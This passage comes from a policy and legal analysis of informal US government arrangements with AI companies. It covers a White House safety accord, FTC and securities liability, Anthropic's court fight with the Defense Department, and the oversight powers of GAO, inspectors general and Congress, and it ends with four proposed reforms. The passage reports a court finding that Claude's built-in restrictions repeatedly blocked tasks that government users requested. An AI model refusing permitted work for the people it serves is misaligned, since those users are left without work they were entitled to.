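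| Hides a bad audit and releases the model | Possible case, especially if customers suffer harm | Possible case, if silence made earlier statements misleading |

The December deadlines are harder to use in court than the accord because the White House published them, whereas executives signed the accord. A company that has not repeated the deadlines in its own words can argue that any misleading statement was not its own. The roadmaps due on December 31 could matter legally because the companies themselves are supposed to announce them.

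Securities law may be the stronger threat. If a company worth $1 trillion lost 2 percent of its value after a false safety claim came to light, its shareholders would lose $20 billion, and lawyers would have good reason to take the case. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, and Anthropic was preparing to go public when it signed. When a company goes public, buyers can sue over a material false statement in its registration document without proving that it meant to deceive them. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This gives it some protection, but a general warning would not excuse a false claim about an audit.

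The FTC has acted against false claims about AI before. In August 2026 it finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over claims about an "active listening" marketing service (FTC (2026)). Those claims described a product the firms were selling, but it would be harder to show that customers chose a chatbot because its maker had promised to have a board committee.

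Even a small settlement could have a large effect. In such cases the FTC often obtains an order that binds the company for many years, with civil penalties for each violation. If a company broke a promise to have outside audits, the agency could use such an order to make them a legal requirement.

The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies under the same law. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agency opened the investigation in the summer and confirmed it the day after the accord. The agency was drafting formal demands that could compel executives to testify, and planned to request information from METR. If it can demand an auditor's files, it could see findings that the accord sends only to a board.

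Ferguson therefore helps the companies carry out the accord while his agency investigates two of the signers. He knows what they promised, but he might be reluctant to say that a project he helps lead has failed. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports, however, that he doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree to limit AI development. Antitrust law could also restrict what the signers agree to at their regular meetings. Shared testing standards would probably be acceptable, but a joint decision to delay products would be much riskier.

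### Speed and the alternative in the Senate

Supporters can point out that the accord took about a week to go from a dinner conversation to six signatures. Congress rarely passes a technical law in under a year, and the text could be out of date when it passes. If the companies meet their first deadlines, they will have safety teams and auditors about three months after signing. They can also revise their controls as models change, without waiting for Congress to vote.

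Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei, who has called for slower AI development, said "we can win safely" if the companies and the president work together (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). A company that spends time on audits may lose customers to rivals that don't, and a joint promise helps with this problem, which no company can solve alone.

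Rugaber and colleagues report that after the accord's quick start, the companies went more than two months without deadlines, and that some of what they promised was already under way or part of earlier commitments. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber's team that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, wants Congress to act, and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

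The accord states that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." A law could require the accord's four layers and add provisions the accord lacks, such as a date for the first audit, a public summary and a penalty.

In September 2025, a year before the accord, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter system in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program, and would fine those that released a system without complying at least $1 million a day. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress on January 3, 2027, three days after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

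## Who can review an arrangement that has no contract

Under the White House accord, an AI company's auditor reports to the company's own board. Several outside bodies can also examine dealings between the government and companies, but each needs something to base a review on, which an informal arrangement may not provide.

| Reviewer | What it needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts | An injured plaintiff and usually a final decision by an agency | Block or cancel the decision |
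| GAO, on protests | A procurement, or a claim that there should have been one | Recommend a new competition or other remedy |
| GAO, on audits and spending | A federal program or federal money | Publish findings and legal opinions |
| Inspectors general | A program of their own agency | Demand documents and publish findings |
| Congressional committees | A legislative purpose and, for a subpoena, usually the majority's support | Demand evidence, hold hearings, change laws and budgets |
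| The public | An agency record or an advisory committee | Request papers, attend meetings, sue for access |

### Who can sue, and over what

A plaintiff has standing in federal court only after suffering a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. Paying taxes is not normally enough. In *DaimlerChrysler Corp. v. Cuno* (2006), Ohio taxpayers challenged a state tax credit for a carmaker expanding its Jeep factory in Toledo. The Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because nobody could say whether the credit would raise their taxes. A taxpayer who thought the Energy Department was charging Brookfield too little rent at Paducah would have the same problem.

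People with a more direct stake have a better chance in court. A Paducah resident who expected noise or pollution could challenge the environmental review. A chip company that wanted to supply Oak Ridge could argue that it had lost a chance to compete for Lux, though it would be suing a valuable customer.

The plaintiff also needs a final agency action to challenge, because that is generally all courts can review under the Administrative Procedure Act. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final only if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. A press release praising a voluntary pledge normally has no legal consequences. The president is not an agency, so the act does not cover the president's own decisions.

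Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department tested how informal an action can be and still count as final. In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department later demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

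In a social media post on February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He also told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The government argued that Hegseth could not have meant his ban on doing business with Anthropic literally, because he had no authority to impose it. Lin held that the ban was still a final action, because Hegseth had announced a settled decision, effective immediately, and companies had reason to fear losing military work if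 they ignored it. She cited a 2003 case in which an appeals court treated an Environmental Protection Agency press release as a binding regulation.

Lin also found that the Defense Department and eight other agencies, including Energy and the Treasury, had taken final action by ordering their staff to stop using Claude. The Commerce Department, NASA and three others had taken only interim steps, so Lin ruled for them on that claim. An agency can therefore be harder to sue before it takes final action.

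Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and Trump was not a defendant. But the court could still stop agencies from carrying out his order.

### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company, but they violate the First Amendment if they use threats to suppress speech. The main precedent is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court held that the commission's practice was unconstitutional censorship.

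The court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this would be unconstitutional if true. Courts consider four main factors:

- the official's wording and tone;
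- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient;
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat;
- whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The request at least partly fits the factor on regulatory power, because the NSA's director decides which of the companies' models are "covered". Publishing mathematics is also a form of speech. But the wording of the request is secret, and no report describes an explicit threat.

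The Commerce Department's call to Intel sounds more like coercion, because the department's lawyer warned of consequences. But the department wanted shares from Intel and was not trying to suppress its speech, so the First Amendment would probably not help the company.

Third parties may also lack standing to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because they had not shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were likely to cause future removals. An outside cryptographer who wanted the companies to publish their findings might lack standing for a similar reason.

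Judges have disagreed about whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. Lin found that it did, relying partly on *Vullo*. The department's memorandum had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which would be odd if he feared sabotage.

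The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion in September, in a 2–1 ruling on a separate exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. The judges also accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.

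The same court had refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company that challenged the NSA's request could expect a court to show the government similar deference.

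The September ruling may not be final. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and at the hearing in May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that favored the executive.

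Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. That would leave courts with less evidence. Lin could rely on public posts and a written memorandum, but Intel's notes of its phone call became public only because a shareholder sued.

### Bid protests need a procurement

GAO closed 1,676 bid protests in fiscal 2025. It told Congress that it upheld 14 percent of those it decided on the merits, and that in many other cases the contracting agency voluntarily corrected the problem before a decision.

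Companies generally cannot use GAO's protest process to challenge an agreement that is not a procurement contract. In 2006 NASA offered up to $500 million to companies developing spacecraft that could supply the International Space Station. It signed other transaction agreements with the two winners, SpaceX and Rocketplane Kistler. GAO dismissed a losing company's protest for lack of jurisdiction (*Exploration Partners, LLC*, 2006).

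The one exception is that GAO will hear a company's claim that the agency should have used a procurement contract, if the company files in time. Exploration Partners would have had to make that claim before the deadline for proposals.

A rival of AMD could have protested Lux to GAO by arguing that the Energy Department was really buying a supercomputer. There was no known invitation for proposals, and so no deadline for submitting them. Without one, GAO's rules generally give a company ten days to protest after it learns, or should have learned, the grounds for doing so. The rival would have had to work out from a press release whether the "partnership" was a purchase.

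GAO can also review a purchase only if the buyer is a federal agency. It dismissed a protest over a purchase by an association of food and drug officials because the Food and Drug Administration had only provided the money. For the same reason, GAO could lack jurisdiction over RTI's purchases for the Genesis consortium.

The Court of Federal Claims has applied a similar limit. SpaceX challenged the Air Force's launch development agreements with three rivals. According to PubKGroup, the court held that it had no jurisdiction because the agreements were not procurement contracts. Some of the court's judges have since accepted cases in which an other transaction agreement was a step toward a purchase.

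### GAO's audits and spending opinions

GAO does not need a contract to audit a federal program. In February 2026 it examined an Energy Department office that had committed more than $18 billion to about 100 clean energy projects. GAO found that staff losses and other changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy Department Lacks Clean Energy Oversight, Watchdog Says* (2026). If the department's AI programs have also lost staff, the department may have nobody to monitor even a well-written agreement.

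GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), an audit of AI purchases, reports that officials struggled to understand AI costs and to find technical experts who could evaluate companies' proposals. Officials would need the same expertise to estimate what free computing is worth. GAO does not appear to have published an audit of the Genesis memoranda or the shared supercomputers.

GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them, and it may have trouble getting records from the White House. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for information about the people his energy task force had consulted. A judge dismissed the case because the head of GAO lacked standing, and GAO did not appeal.

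GAO also issues legal opinions on spending, often when a member of Congress asks. Some concern impoundment, which means withholding money that Congress has provided. In May 2025 GAO concluded that the Transportation Department had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers by suspending approval of states' plans.

If the Energy Department had withheld money meant for physics to save it for Genesis, GAO could ask whether that was an impoundment. Choosing physics projects that use AI over others in the same program would not normally be an impoundment.

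The executive branch can reject GAO's opinions. The head of GAO can sue to release impounded money, but GAO's only such lawsuit, in 1975, ended without a ruling on the law. Private recipients may be unable to sue instead, because the Supreme Court found in a September 2025 emergency order on foreign aid that the impoundment law probably bars them from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act.

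### Inspectors general

Inspectors general can examine almost any program in their own agency without waiting for a complaint. They can subpoena a company's documents, including those that a Freedom of Information Act request would not reach. Most cannot force people outside the government to testify, and none can cancel an arrangement.

Inspectors general can uncover benefits to companies that would not appear in a budget or press release. In 2013, NASA's inspector general reviewed the agency's dealings with H211, a company owned by Google's top executives that kept aircraft at a NASA airfield in California and flew some research missions for the agency. H211 had also bought government fuel at a discount for private flights, which saved it between $3.3 million and $5.3 million. The inspector general attributed this to a misunderstanding between officials, not misconduct, and found no loss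 to the government, but the discount still gave H211 an advantage over other private aircraft operators.

The president can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Energy Department's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law by dismissing eight of them without the required notice to Congress, but did not reinstate them.

### Committees and their minority members

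A congressional committee can subpoena both agencies and companies, but the majority party normally decides whether to issue a subpoena. Senator Warren, a member of the minority, could only write to David Sacks about a federal backstop.

Enforcing a subpoena against the executive branch can take years. A House committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021. Threatening an agency's budget can work faster, if a committee's leaders are willing to do it.

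A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an agency, which gives minority members another route. Democrats used it in 2017 to seek records of Trump's company's lease of the Old Post Office in Washington, a federal building it had turned into a hotel. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that they could sue for the records. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the Democrats dropped the case, so members who wanted to see the Paducah lease could not be sure that a court would enforce their request.

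### Trade secrets and advisory committees

In 2019, the Supreme Court broadened the trade-secret exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamps. To withhold a company's information, the government no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. It is enough that the company keeps the information private, at least if the government has promised confidentiality. An AI company can therefore strengthen its case for secrecy by asking for such a promise.

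But the exemption covers only information an agency obtained from outside. In 2010 an appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to give Bloomberg News records of its emergency loans to banks, partly because the Federal Reserve's own regional banks had generated the information. By the same reasoning, an agency would find it harder to withhold its own promises in a memorandum than a company's cost data. Requests can also be slow, and Bloomberg waited nearly three years for the records.

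The Federal Advisory Committee Act has helped outsiders in at least one recent case. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had violated the act by having five outside researchers write a climate report in secret. By then the department had published the report and dissolved the group.

Officials can also set up a group so that the Federal Advisory Committee Act doesn't apply to it. Vice President Cheney's energy task force consulted companies, but its official members all worked for the government. An appeals court held in 2005 that outsiders become members only if they have a vote or veto over the group's decisions. If the Super Intelligence Force consists only of federal officials, it can meet AI companies regularly without opening the meetings to the public.

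The same court held in 1990 that the act did not cover an expert panel run by a Food and Drug Administration contractor. The Genesis working groups that RTI administers resemble that panel, but a court would look at how closely the Energy Department controls them.

### The case for informality

Informality has advantages, and a full set of procurement rules would remove some of them. The most obvious is speed, as the White House accord showed. But most of the reviews described here take place after officials have acted, so they need not delay anything. A project that is announced quickly can also still be delayed, as Lux and Equinox were.

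Officials may also need to learn before they set firm rules. A law written for the chatbots of 2023 could easily have failed to cover AI agents that break into other organizations' computers. Voluntary arrangements let the government try an approach and change it without much effort. But officials can learn from them only if they keep records and compare results. GAO found that the agencies it spoke with did not regularly collect and share lessons even from AI they had acquired.

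Private investors also take risks that taxpayers would otherwise bear. At OpenAI's Ohio campus, Nvidia, not the government, gave the guarantee. This is a strong argument for leaving the investment decisions to the companies, but a weaker one against disclosure, because the public may still contribute land and staff time, and households may pay some of the power costs.

Elections offer another form of accountability, because the president, unlike contracting officers and judges, answers to voters for these arrangements. Voters responded in November 2026 to data centers, which they could see, but they cannot judge a memorandum they haven't read. Trump also cannot run again, and OpenAI's lease will outlast the next several presidential terms.

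NASA's spacecraft program suggests that a government can keep most of these advantages without secrecy. NASA avoided ordinary purchasing rules but invited proposals publicly, fixed its contribution in advance and paid companies only when they reached milestones. It also expected them to raise their own money. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough, and NASA ended its agreement with the company in 2007 after paying about $32 million. SpaceX's capsule reached the space station in 2012.

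### Four reforms

**Publishing memoranda.** Since 2023, the State Department has had to publish significant non-binding documents signed with other countries. Congress could apply the same rule to memoranda with companies. The Energy Department already publishes a template for its binding Genesis awards, *Other Transaction Agreement for Advancing the Genesis Mission* (2026). The 24 Genesis memoranda would be a good place to start. If they commit nobody to anything, most of their text can hardly be commercially sensitive, and officials could redact any parts that are.

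**A register of in-kind contributions.** A 2017 law requires NASA to post its Space Act agreements, with an estimate of the agency resources committed to each. A wider register could cover what companies give as well. Suppose a laboratory accepts computing credits with a list price of $10 million. It would normally have paid $7 million for them, uses 60 percent, and spends $500,000 of staff time adapting its software:

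$7 million × 0.60 − $0.5 million = $3.7 million

The register would show a net benefit of $3.7 million beside the $10 million in the press release. A threshold of, say, $1 million would keep the paperwork manageable, and inspectors general could check a sample of the valuations. Access to scientific data or a president's endorsement would be much harder to price, so the register should describe such benefits without assigning them a dollar value.

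Anthropic's case shows why a law that requires notice to Congress should specify what the notice must contain. Before labeling a company a supply chain risk, Hegseth had to tell several committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. He sent six identical notices that included neither. Lin counted the omission among the errors that made the label unlawful. That finding would have been difficult if the law had only required him to "inform" Congress.

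A notice of an informal arrangement could state how the agency chose the company, what each side will provide and which appropriation covers the federal share. Agencies could send it within ten days after signing, so that it would not delay the arrangement. Requests like the NSA's could go to the intelligence committees in secret, so that someone outside the executive branch could at least question those requests.

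A memorandum could expire after two years unless the agency renewed it and published a short account of what the memorandum had achieved. An end date would also be useful in a request like the NSA's. It would be less suitable for a power plant or data center, because investors need commitments that last for decades, but those projects need binding contracts anyway.

All four reforms could encourage officials to put less in writing. A publication rule, for example, would not have covered the Commerce Department's call to Intel. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring officials to keep a dated record whenever they ask a company to give up shares, hand over revenue, or delay research or a product. The record could stay confidential at first, but inspectors general and the relevant committees should be able to read it.
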